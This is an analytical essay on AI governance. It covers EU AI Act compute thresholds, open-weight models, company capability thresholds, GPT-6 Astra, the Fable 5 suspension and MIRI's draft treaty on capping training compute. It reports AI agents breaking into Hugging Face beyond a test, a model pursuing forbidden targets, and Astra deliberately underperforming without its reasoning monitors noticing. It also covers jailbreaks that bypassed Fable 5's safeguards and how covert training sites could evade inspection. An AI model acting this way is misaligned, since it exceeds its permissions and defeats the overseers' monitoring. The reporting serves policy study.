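The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model, such as those behind chatbots, on the Union's market, wherever the company is based. It also covers foreign companies whose AI systems produce output for use in the Union. The Act's preamble lists direct download among the ways of placing a model on the market, so a developer in Hangzhou cannot easily escape the Act by publishing a model's weights instead of selling access to it.

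The Act combines the two kinds of rule that arms control has used. Whether it applies depends on where a model is put on the market, and the developer's duties depend partly on what the model can do. The strictest duties are for models with "systemic risk", meaning those at least as capable as the most advanced models. Like the American order of 2023, the Act uses compute as a proxy for capability, and it presumes systemic risk when a model's training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk.

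Engineers usually estimate the number of operations used in training by multiplying six by the number of parameters used for each token and by the number of training tokens (short pieces of text or other data). Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters but uses about 32 billion of them for each token. Moonshot trained it on roughly 30 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 32 billion × 30 trillion, or about 5.8 × 10^24 operations. A model as large as the one in the copying example can therefore fall below the EU's threshold.

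Epoch AI's estimates show how poorly compute now tracks ability. Its capabilities index combines results from many tests.

| Model | Released | Weights | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Score on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Closed | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
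| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Open | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4 with just over a quarter of the training compute. It does about as well as Grok 4, which may have used more than 80 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, though Epoch AI calls its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. The presumption would cover GPT-4, an obsolete model from 2023, and miss three much better open-weight models. Larger recent models such as Kimi K3 may well exceed the threshold. To cover models below it, the Commission would have to use its power to designate them one at a time.

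### Open-weight models and the powers of August 2026

The AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from preparing the technical documentation that other developers must provide to regulators and business customers. They still need a policy for complying with copyright law and must publish a summary of their training data. To qualify for the exemption, a developer has to publish the weights under a licence that lets people use, modify and share the model freely. Some of the leading models probably do not qualify. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest Qwen model and that Moonshot tightened its terms between Kimi K2 and K3.

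A model with systemic risk loses the exemption entirely. Its developer must test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights against theft. Publishing the weights undermines some of this work. The UK's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers can no longer monitor or ban users once the weights are public. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still helps for a while, but users with the weights can often undo this training easily.

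On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. It can demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are a serious threat to OpenAI or Google, which have offices, staff and customers in Europe, but a weaker one to a developer that publishes its weights from China and earns nothing in the EU.

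A recall would also work differently for closed and open-weight models. OpenAI could comply by cutting off its European customers. Moonshot could take down its official download, and the big hosting companies would probably stop offering the model, but copies already downloaded would remain. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties as users under the Act. The Commission therefore has the most influence over an open-weight model before publication, when the developer has the only copies and can still change or withhold it.

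A newer EU ban on apps that generate sexual deepfakes took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Euronews' *Ue, entra in vigore il divieto di app che generano deepfake* (2026). It has a similar limit. Officials can act against a commercial app through app stores and payment companies, but someone who runs an open-weight image model at home uses neither.

### Models that developers kept out of Europe

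In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because of what it called an unpredictable regulatory environment. It was mainly concerned about whether privacy law let it train on Europeans' data, rather than about the AI Act. When Meta published the models in September as part of Llama 3.2, the licence gave no rights in them to people living in the EU or to companies with their main place of business there. Europeans could still use products that others had built with the models. Llama 4, released in April 2025, had the same exclusion. The Chinese company Tencent excluded the EU, Britain and South Korea from the licence for its video model HunyuanVideo.

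A licence clause does not stop people from downloading a model, because others can repost the files. Meta also has little reason to sue a student in Lyon who uses them. The exclusion matters more to European companies, which do not want to build a product on a model they have no right to use.

Excluding the EU also shifts responsibility under the AI Act. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for the European market counts as the model's provider. A small software firm in Munich that builds on a Meta model could then have to provide the documentation that Meta had avoided.

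Other companies delayed their EU launches. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, some months after launching it in the United States and Britain, once it had answered questions from Ireland's privacy regulator. OpenAI's video generator Sora opened to most of the world in December 2024 and reached the EU at the end of February 2025. These delays affected everyone in the EU, because users could not download either product.

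### How long open models take to catch up

When a company or regulator keeps a closed model out of Europe, Europeans may be able to download an equivalent open model later. Estimates of the wait depend on the measure used. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open model with the first public closed model that matched its score on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

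Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for January to May 2026, up from three in its previous measurement. The American government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind on tests in five fields. Raschka's short lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro is the newest figure but may not be typical, and developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

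The lag is somewhat longer for cyberattacks. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a longer test, models had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months during most of 2025.

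Epoch AI's separate cyber index produced a similar result in October 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the newer GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3 in July and found it well below the newest closed models. According to TechInformed, it completed an average of 17 steps of the network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The agencies still judged it capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-protected bank.

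Open models can also be much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one run of the long test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. But how well open models perform depends on the hardware available to run them. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of Mozilla's report, the best open model that fits on a single server is 10 index points below the leading model, and the best one that fits on a single chip is 23 points below. An estimated lag of a few months is therefore realistic for a company with a rack of servers, but too short for a person with one graphics card.

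### Evidence on distillation

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, may be one reason open models catch up so fast. DeepSeek's technical report on R1 describes training a much smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples, including answers from R1. That model solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard American mathematics contest. The same small model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead.

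In that experiment DeepSeek owned the teacher, R1, and had built the student on an open-weight model from Alibaba. Proving that a developer has distilled a rival's model without permission is harder. Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of doing this with a model from Anthropic, and The Decoder suggested that the weak cyber results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 fit the accusation. They may, but the results would look the same if Moonshot had put less effort into cyber skills.

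Distillation also creates a problem for the EU's compute threshold, because a student model's own training run can be small even when its teacher's was far above 10^25 FLOP. Closed developers have little legal protection against distillation. According to @IT, they complain of broken terms of service rather than infringed copyright, because lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers model weights. Those terms bind only the people who accepted them, and a customer abroad using a false name is hard to sue.

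### One model for the world, or none for Europe

The law professor Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules through company decisions. A company that wants European customers may apply the EU's rules everywhere if making two versions of a product is costly. The theory fits AI training well because developers spend too much on a leading model to train a separate one for Europe, so the tests and security that the AI Act requires also benefit customers in countries such as Brazil. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models in 2025, but Meta refused.

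Access is much easier to divide by territory than training. A developer can block European users by their internet addresses or add a sentence to a licence, and companies do this, as Meta's exclusion and Sora's late arrival show. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that export controls push buyers towards substitutes. European users have the same reason to switch if a rule keeps a product out. Chinese models are one available substitute, and by @IT's account they grew from 4.5% of companies' use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in early 2025 to 63% in July 2026. However, this is only one marketplace, and closed developers took 96% of its model revenue in mid-2025, so companies still paid for the best models when they needed them.

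The evidence supports Bradford's argument for companies that earn money in Europe, which have mostly complied or returned after a delay with modified products. Developers of open-weight models are different, because people in Europe can keep using their models even after the developers have denied offering them there.

This gives the Commission a reason to be careful about driving closed developers away. If one of them withdrew a model tomorrow, Europeans could probably download a similar one within two to eight months. The developer of that replacement might have tested it less and could not switch it off. Some Europeans would still have good reasons to want it. When attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, its staff asked leading closed models for help with the response, but the models' built-in safeguards blocked the requests, so the staff used an open GLM model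 instead.

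## Capability thresholds for cyber, chemical and biological risks

The safeguards that blocked Hugging Face's staff exist because developers treat some abilities of a general model much as governments treat weapons. A model that can debug a website may also be able to break into a hospital's network. The largest developers have therefore set capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability at which they must add safeguards to a model or withhold it.

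Capability thresholds follow the weapons-based approach because they depend on what a model can do, not on where it runs. But a capability has no physical form to inspect, so a threshold's usefulness depends on how well the capability is defined and tested.

### What the levels mean and who applies them

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has two capability levels. A model at the High level would significantly increase an existing danger, while one at the Critical level could create a new kind of danger. Anthropic also has two levels for chemical and biological (CB) weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones.

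| Level | What the model can do | Assessment in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High (cyber) | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | OpenAI has treated models as High since February |
| OpenAI Critical (cyber) | Find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general goal | GPT-6 Astra meets it |
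| Anthropic CB-1 | Significantly help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon | Claude Mythos 5.1 meets it |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon | Claude Mythos 5.1 falls short, "with some uncertainty" |

OpenAI must put safeguards on a High model before releasing it. A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well, because it could do damage while still inside the company. Under the 2025 framework, staff must halt further development of such a model until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

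OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. Senior management can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Anthropic also judges its own models. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, has been able to request outside review of its risk reports, according to Anthropic's (2026) policy history. Neither company has anything like the OPCW's inspectors, and each has a commercial interest in selling the models it judges.

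Developers can also change how they define a threshold. Anthropic revised CB-2 on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it launched a more capable model, Claude Mythos 5. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording covered help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new wording, which Anthropic described as a clarification, requires a model that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. In its June safety report, reproduced in *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but did not reach CB-2. That conclusion would have been harder to defend under the old wording. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the revision, but a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention cannot change the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon on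 its own.

Anthropic has been more cautious than its formal findings required. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that the company added protections against both CB risks in June, although it judged that the model had reached only CB-1. The article recommends setting intermediate levels in advance that partial evidence could trigger. A company would then be less able to persuade itself of a convenient answer after seeing the results.

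### GPT-6 Astra, from warning to release

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights and set automated monitors to watch its reasoning and actions. The company also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

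OpenAI had recently learned how much harm a model can do before release. Its own AI agents broke into Hugging Face when they were supposed to be taking a cyber test called ExploitGym. Astra was not one of those agents, but after the incident OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, and delayed larger training runs for future versions of Astra until 28 August.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks that use known flaws. Astra might have seen some of the answers during training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Astra took control far more often than its predecessor,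 GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It wrote a web page that broke out of the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user full control. These results fit the definition of Critical better than the benchmark scores do, because the flaws were unknown and the targets were well protected. The definition also requires success against "many" real systems, and what counts as "many" is a matter of judgement.

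It is harder to say whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development. It restarted its large training run four days before it declared Astra Critical, but only after setting new security requirements, so it can argue that the safeguards came first. The 2025 framework did not specify which safeguards were required. AI Lab Watch criticized this at the time in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, writing that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it sets no level of assurance for safeguards.

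OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. The public version could review code for security problems but blocked requests to write exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. At first, only a small group of testers could use its advanced cyber abilities. Other approved defenders were to get access later through Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* describes as an access tier for authorised security work.

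Some users try to get round such limits with jailbreaks, prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, a patient attacker would have roughly even odds of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why OpenAI also runs separate programs that scan conversations for misuse and applies stricter limits to accounts that look risky.

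Other safeguards are meant to stop Astra from acting without permission. OpenAI simulated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident, gave each model very hard tasks and left tempting targets in the security systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI still monitors Astra whenever it uses tools and stops actions that look unauthorised. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that this may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

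### Testing for attacks and weapons

Public institutes also test for these abilities, although they do not decide whether a company has crossed its own threshold. In AISI's 32-step network attack, a model has to find a way in, collect passwords and move from one machine to the next. Failing an early step usually prevents it from reaching later ones, and its score is the average number of steps it completes. Linking the steps makes the test more realistic than a set of separate puzzles, since a model that is good at finding flaws may still fail to navigate a large network.

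AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, giving each 10 million tokens per attempt. The average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the leading American models reached 28.5 by July. This is good evidence of progress, although the network had no defenders.

Help with biological weapons is much harder to measure, because the work is partly manual and nobody can ethically test the final step. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted harmless laboratory tasks instead, with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Together, the tasks represented the main stages of producing a virus from genetic material, and the main outcome was whether a participant could complete the core of that process.

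About 5.2% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without it, which was not a significant difference. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. At growing cells, for example, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, but a gap of that size could still have been due to chance.

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists. It cannot rule out a smaller effect, because only about nine people in both groups completed the process. It is also weak evidence about models released a year later, and it did not test how much models might help an experienced team. Anthropic's finding that recent models reach CB-1 is based on other evidence. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's policy, mentions that Claude Mythos Preview gave specific advice that saved even experts substantial time. Good advice does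 not guarantee good laboratory work, so treating these models as CB-1 is partly a precaution.

For CB-2, Anthropic relies heavily on experts who question the model and judge its ideas. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably falls short of the threshold but finds the evidence thin. Anthropic may have used fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The review also objects that Anthropic did not ask anyone outside the company to check the result, although it had done so for other risks, such as the model's ability to speed up AI research.

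### Why a model can pass a threshold after release

A test measures what a model achieves with particular tools, instructions and resources. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model designs RNA sequences, a task relevant to biology research, with a budget of two hours of tool use and one million tokens. The reviewers estimate that the human participants had between two and ten times the resources, and they suspect that the model would have scored higher with more. AISI observed this effect directly in its network test. Increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, which requires money but no extra skill from the attacker, improved some results by up to 59%.

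What a model can do also depends on its tools. A model that can only write text may describe an attack correctly but be unable to carry it out. If someone connects the same model to a program that runs its commands and reports the errors, it can correct its mistakes and try again. Better tools often appear months after a model's release. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. Its framework calls for new tests when the company significantly changes a released model, for instance by letting customers train it further.

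Safeguards can lower a model's test scores by hiding its capabilities. If a model refuses to answer a question about nerve agents, the tester learns that the refusal worked, but not whether the model could have answered. OpenAI tests versions that rarely refuse, and Anthropic tests its model with the safeguards removed. Their scores measure what an attacker could do after defeating the safeguards, which is more than an ordinary customer can do.

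Testers also have to consider whether a model is deliberately underperforming, because a low score on a dangerous task is weaker evidence of safety if the model can hide what it can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing. Those monitors read the model's written reasoning, and Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down anything incriminating. However, OpenAI induced this behaviour on purpose, and its other tests found Astra more obedient than its predecessor.

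A developer that keeps a model's weights private can block more requests or withdraw the model if it discovers a dangerous capability after release. A developer that publishes the weights cannot do this for copies people have already downloaded, so it needs to leave a larger margin below any threshold.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Mythos 5, which only a few approved partners could use, but it has stronger safeguards and was available to anyone. Three days later the US government applied export controls to both models.

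According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The order barred foreign nationals from both models, even inside the United States, much as the encryption rules of the 1990s had treated showing software to a foreigner as an export. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it cut everyone off. The programmer Simon Willison, who was running a script that messaged Fable 5 every minute, recorded that it stopped answering at 9:59 that evening, Washington time (Willison, 2026).

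The government lifted the controls on 30 June, about 18 days later, and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new safety filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless programming requests. *Fable's return and fallout* describes the order as the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model.

Anthropic's own tests suggest that the order did little for security. Several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Foreigners lost access to Fable 5 but could get the same help from other models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in ending the controls, though it also reports that the government's testing centre, CAISI, found both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong.

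The dispute also showed that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four questions: how far they take a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work it takes to turn them into a real attack, and how easily others can find them. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would score low on the first question because other models already offered the same help. That score would fall further as other models improve, even if the jailbreak stayed the same.

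### Which thresholds are law

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their thresholds voluntarily and can rewrite them. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and stay more protective than the rival. This exception resembles the reservations to the Geneva Protocol, although those did not require a state to remain more restrained than the country that broke the rules.

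Two laws now give some company promises legal force. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The EU AI Act sets binding duties for models with systemic risk, although its code of practice is voluntary. Neither law contains OpenAI's definition of Critical or Anthropic's of CB-2. Developers set their own levels within these duties, and regulators can then hold them to what they have written.

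The companies have responded by writing separate documents for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control over AI. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework also includes practices that go beyond what the law currently requires. A company could probably drop such a practice without breaking the law.

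The June order was binding immediately, but it set no public capability threshold that other developers could use to predict when the government would act against them. Anthropic has since called for strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers, with a transparent process for government involvement in releases.

### Is AI the wrong kind of thing to control?

Michaela Dodge, a defence scholar, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several chip companies, argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) that it is a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. They regard it as a general-purpose technology, like an industrial base, in which countries compete for chips, factories, skilled people and electricity. The same model can do legal work, write scam emails and assist with protein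 research on a single day, with "no inspectable change in inventory". Instead of arms control, they want the United States and its allies to deny China the inputs. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, based on a conversation with one of them.

A limit of ten dangerous models per country would mean little, because anyone with the weights can make another copy. The thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic determine who may use certain abilities and which requests the model will answer, rather than limiting the number of models or copies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. A vetted biologist can use Mythos 5.1 for work that Fable 5.1 would block, while a teacher can plan lessons with Fable 5.1 without encountering the restriction.

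Chemistry, like AI, is a general-purpose technology, and the general purpose criterion lets governments ban its use as a weapon without closing the chemical industry. Unlike electricity, AI also involves decisions by developers about whether and how to release advanced models. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that these decisions can directly affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction. If they can, it makes sense to have a rule for them, whatever the model's other uses.

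Thresholds still affect some ordinary use. Astra's monitors sometimes stop harmless work, and the order against Fable 5 took the model away from everyone, including people who used it for harmless tasks such as writing letters. More cautious safeguards will disrupt more harmless use, because harmless and dangerous requests can look the same. Company thresholds also don't address Dodge and Hochberg's main worry, that China would sign an agreement and cheat. An American company can follow its own rules without China's cooperation, but it learns nothing from them about what a Chinese laboratory is doing.

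Dodge and Hochberg also discuss Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic gave selected defenders access first, which Dodge and Hochberg believe only delayed the spread of the ability to attack. They are probably right, since open models have tended to catch up within months. But a delay can do lasting good in cybersecurity, because attackers can't use a flaw once a company has fixed it and its customers have installed the update. Biology has no fix as quick as a software update, so a few months' delay in the spread of CB-2 abilities would do much less good unless governments used the time to prepare vaccines, detection and treatment.

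## Proposed treaties to limit AI training

A developer can test a model against a capability threshold only after training it. Some researchers want governments to act earlier, by agreeing to limit the computing power anyone may use in training. The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group whose leaders believe that AI much more capable than humans would probably kill everyone.

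*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen draft articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and accept that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the articles. A government more worried about cyberattacks than extinction could still want a cap on training, and any such cap would face the same practical problems.

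### What the MIRI draft would ban

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers may train existing models with up to 10^23 additional FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval, and smaller runs need none.

These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-V3.2 took about four times as much computing as the cap allows, even though the model falls below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They therefore set the cap slightly below the computing used to train the leading open models of 2025, to leave a margin for error and for better training methods.

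Before a medium-sized training run, a company would have to submit its training code and give officials supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that it would use only methods on an approved list. The agreement's technical body could examine the model during training and order a pause. It could also make exceptions, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars, but either the United States or China could veto an exception.

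### The sixteen-chip rule

Any group of AI chips would have to be in a declared facility if it had more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Chips in different buildings would count as one group if a fast enough link connected them or they worked on the same task.

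Governments would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. Large data centres could stay where they are, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them over the internet. Members would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction.

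The memory limit is meant to prevent secret training across many machines, but it would also affect people who only run models. A server with eight H200s falls just under the limit, so its owner could keep it in an office and run a trillion-parameter model on it. The weights of Kimi K3 exceed the limit, so holding them all in the chips' memory would require a declared facility unless the user compressed them.

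The draft combines territorial and weapons-based rules.

| Clause | What it restricts | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| No training above 10^24 FLOP | An activity, wherever it happens | Weapons-based |
| No research into more efficient training or better AI chips | A kind of knowledge, wherever people develop it | Weapons-based |
| Large clusters only in declared facilities | Where chips may be | Territorial |
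| Normally no AI chips for states outside the agreement | Where chips may go | Territorial |

The main prohibitions are weapons-based, but enforcing them depends on the territorial rules. The INF Treaty worked similarly while the missiles it banned awaited destruction. Keeping a hundred H100s in an undeclared warehouse would breach the MIRI draft even if nobody had switched them on, so inspectors would not have to prove what the chips had computed.

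### How small a secret site could be

A chip running at about 40% of an H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10^21 in 100 days. Dividing a training cap by the 100-day figure gives the number of chips a cheat would need to reach the cap in that time. The table also shows the chips' power use, based on Sastry and colleagues' figure of 10.2 kilowatts per eight-chip server, and how long the same run would take in a data centre with 100,000 chips.

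| Training cap (FLOP) | Chips for a 100-day run | Power before cooling | Time with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 37 megawatts | 29 days |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 3.7 megawatts | 3 days |
| 10^24 | 290 | 370 kilowatts | 7 hours |
| 10^23 | 29 | 37 kilowatts | 42 minutes |

Each tenfold cut in the cap on training compute also makes the site that inspectors have to find ten times smaller. A secret training run of 10^26 FLOP needs a large industrial building with its own high-capacity power supply. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs 37 servers, which would fit in a large room and draw roughly as much power as a supermarket.

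Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They think satellites are very useful for finding sites with at least 10,000 chips but no help at 100, where investigators would have to rely on sales records, informants and visits. Scher also said it was unclear whether governments could find the smaller data centres in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), a talk on an earlier version of the plan.

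Evasion would be easier by MIRI's own figures, which assume 8-bit numbers and half of peak speed. Each chip is then about two and a half times as fast as in the table, so 117 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. A violator could also use fewer chips for longer. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could keep outside a declared facility, would take about two years under MIRI's assumptions and five under the table's.

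Some of the chips are already hard to trace. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for more than 300 sites of 290 chips each.

A high cap would be easier for inspectors to enforce, but not necessarily safer. A site with 29,000 chips is equally visible whether the cap is 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP. Under the lower cap, inspectors would miss some small breaches but still have a good chance of finding the large ones. The higher cap would make those same small runs legal.

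The draft's registration deadlines reflect how fast each cluster could reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP. Clusters of more than 10,000 chips come under monitoring on the first day, those of more than 1,000 by day 10 and those of more than 100 by day 100. Under MIRI's assumptions, 1,000 chips would need about 12 days to reach the cap and 100 chips about 117. The remaining clusters have two years to register, which is also how long 16 chips would need.

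### Telling training from ordinary use

In a large declared data centre, inspectors know where the chips are but not what they are doing. A training run could reach the cap in a few hours, so monthly visits would be useless. Inspectors posted at the gate, as at the Votkinsk missile plant, could not observe computation, so the draft treaty allows inspectors, cameras and sensors inside the building. If inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the operator must switch the chips off.

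One method of limiting training is to slow the connections between groups of chips. In a common form of training, each group works on different data and then exchanges its changes to the weights with the others. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, each exchange involves sending about 200 gigabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, this takes 27 minutes, and 100,000 exchanges take five years. Running a model only requires sending short questions and answers, so the slow connection has little effect on it.

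However, developers are learning to train with fewer exchanges. If the groups needed one only every 500 steps, the five years would shrink to less than four days. The MIRI draft bans further research on such training, but engineers could still use methods already published.

Another method is to repeat part of the work. The operator records every job, and inspectors choose some at random and rerun them on trusted chips to see whether the results match. If 5% of the records were false and inspectors checked 60, they would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one false record. This tests whether the records at a declared site are true, but it does not detect chips elsewhere. Scher describes the whole field as early-stage research.

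Chips could eventually report what computations they run, much as the location checks proposed for exported chips would report where they are. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that could do this securely even if a government secretly tried to defeat the reporting. Current chips are not secure enough, so the draft treaty begins with on-site inspectors.

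Even perfect monitoring of training would not stop a model from causing harm outside the facility where it runs. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems.

### States outside the agreement

Treaty members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-member countries. They would also need permission to sell those countries other advanced chips. People in non-member countries could still rent chips in a declared facility under the same monitoring as everyone else. The trade rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention create a similar incentive to join.

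The draft allows much stronger enforcement than the chemical weapons ban. If any state, whether or not it is a member, appears to be breaking the limits on training, members could sabotage that state's computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, would review the action afterwards.

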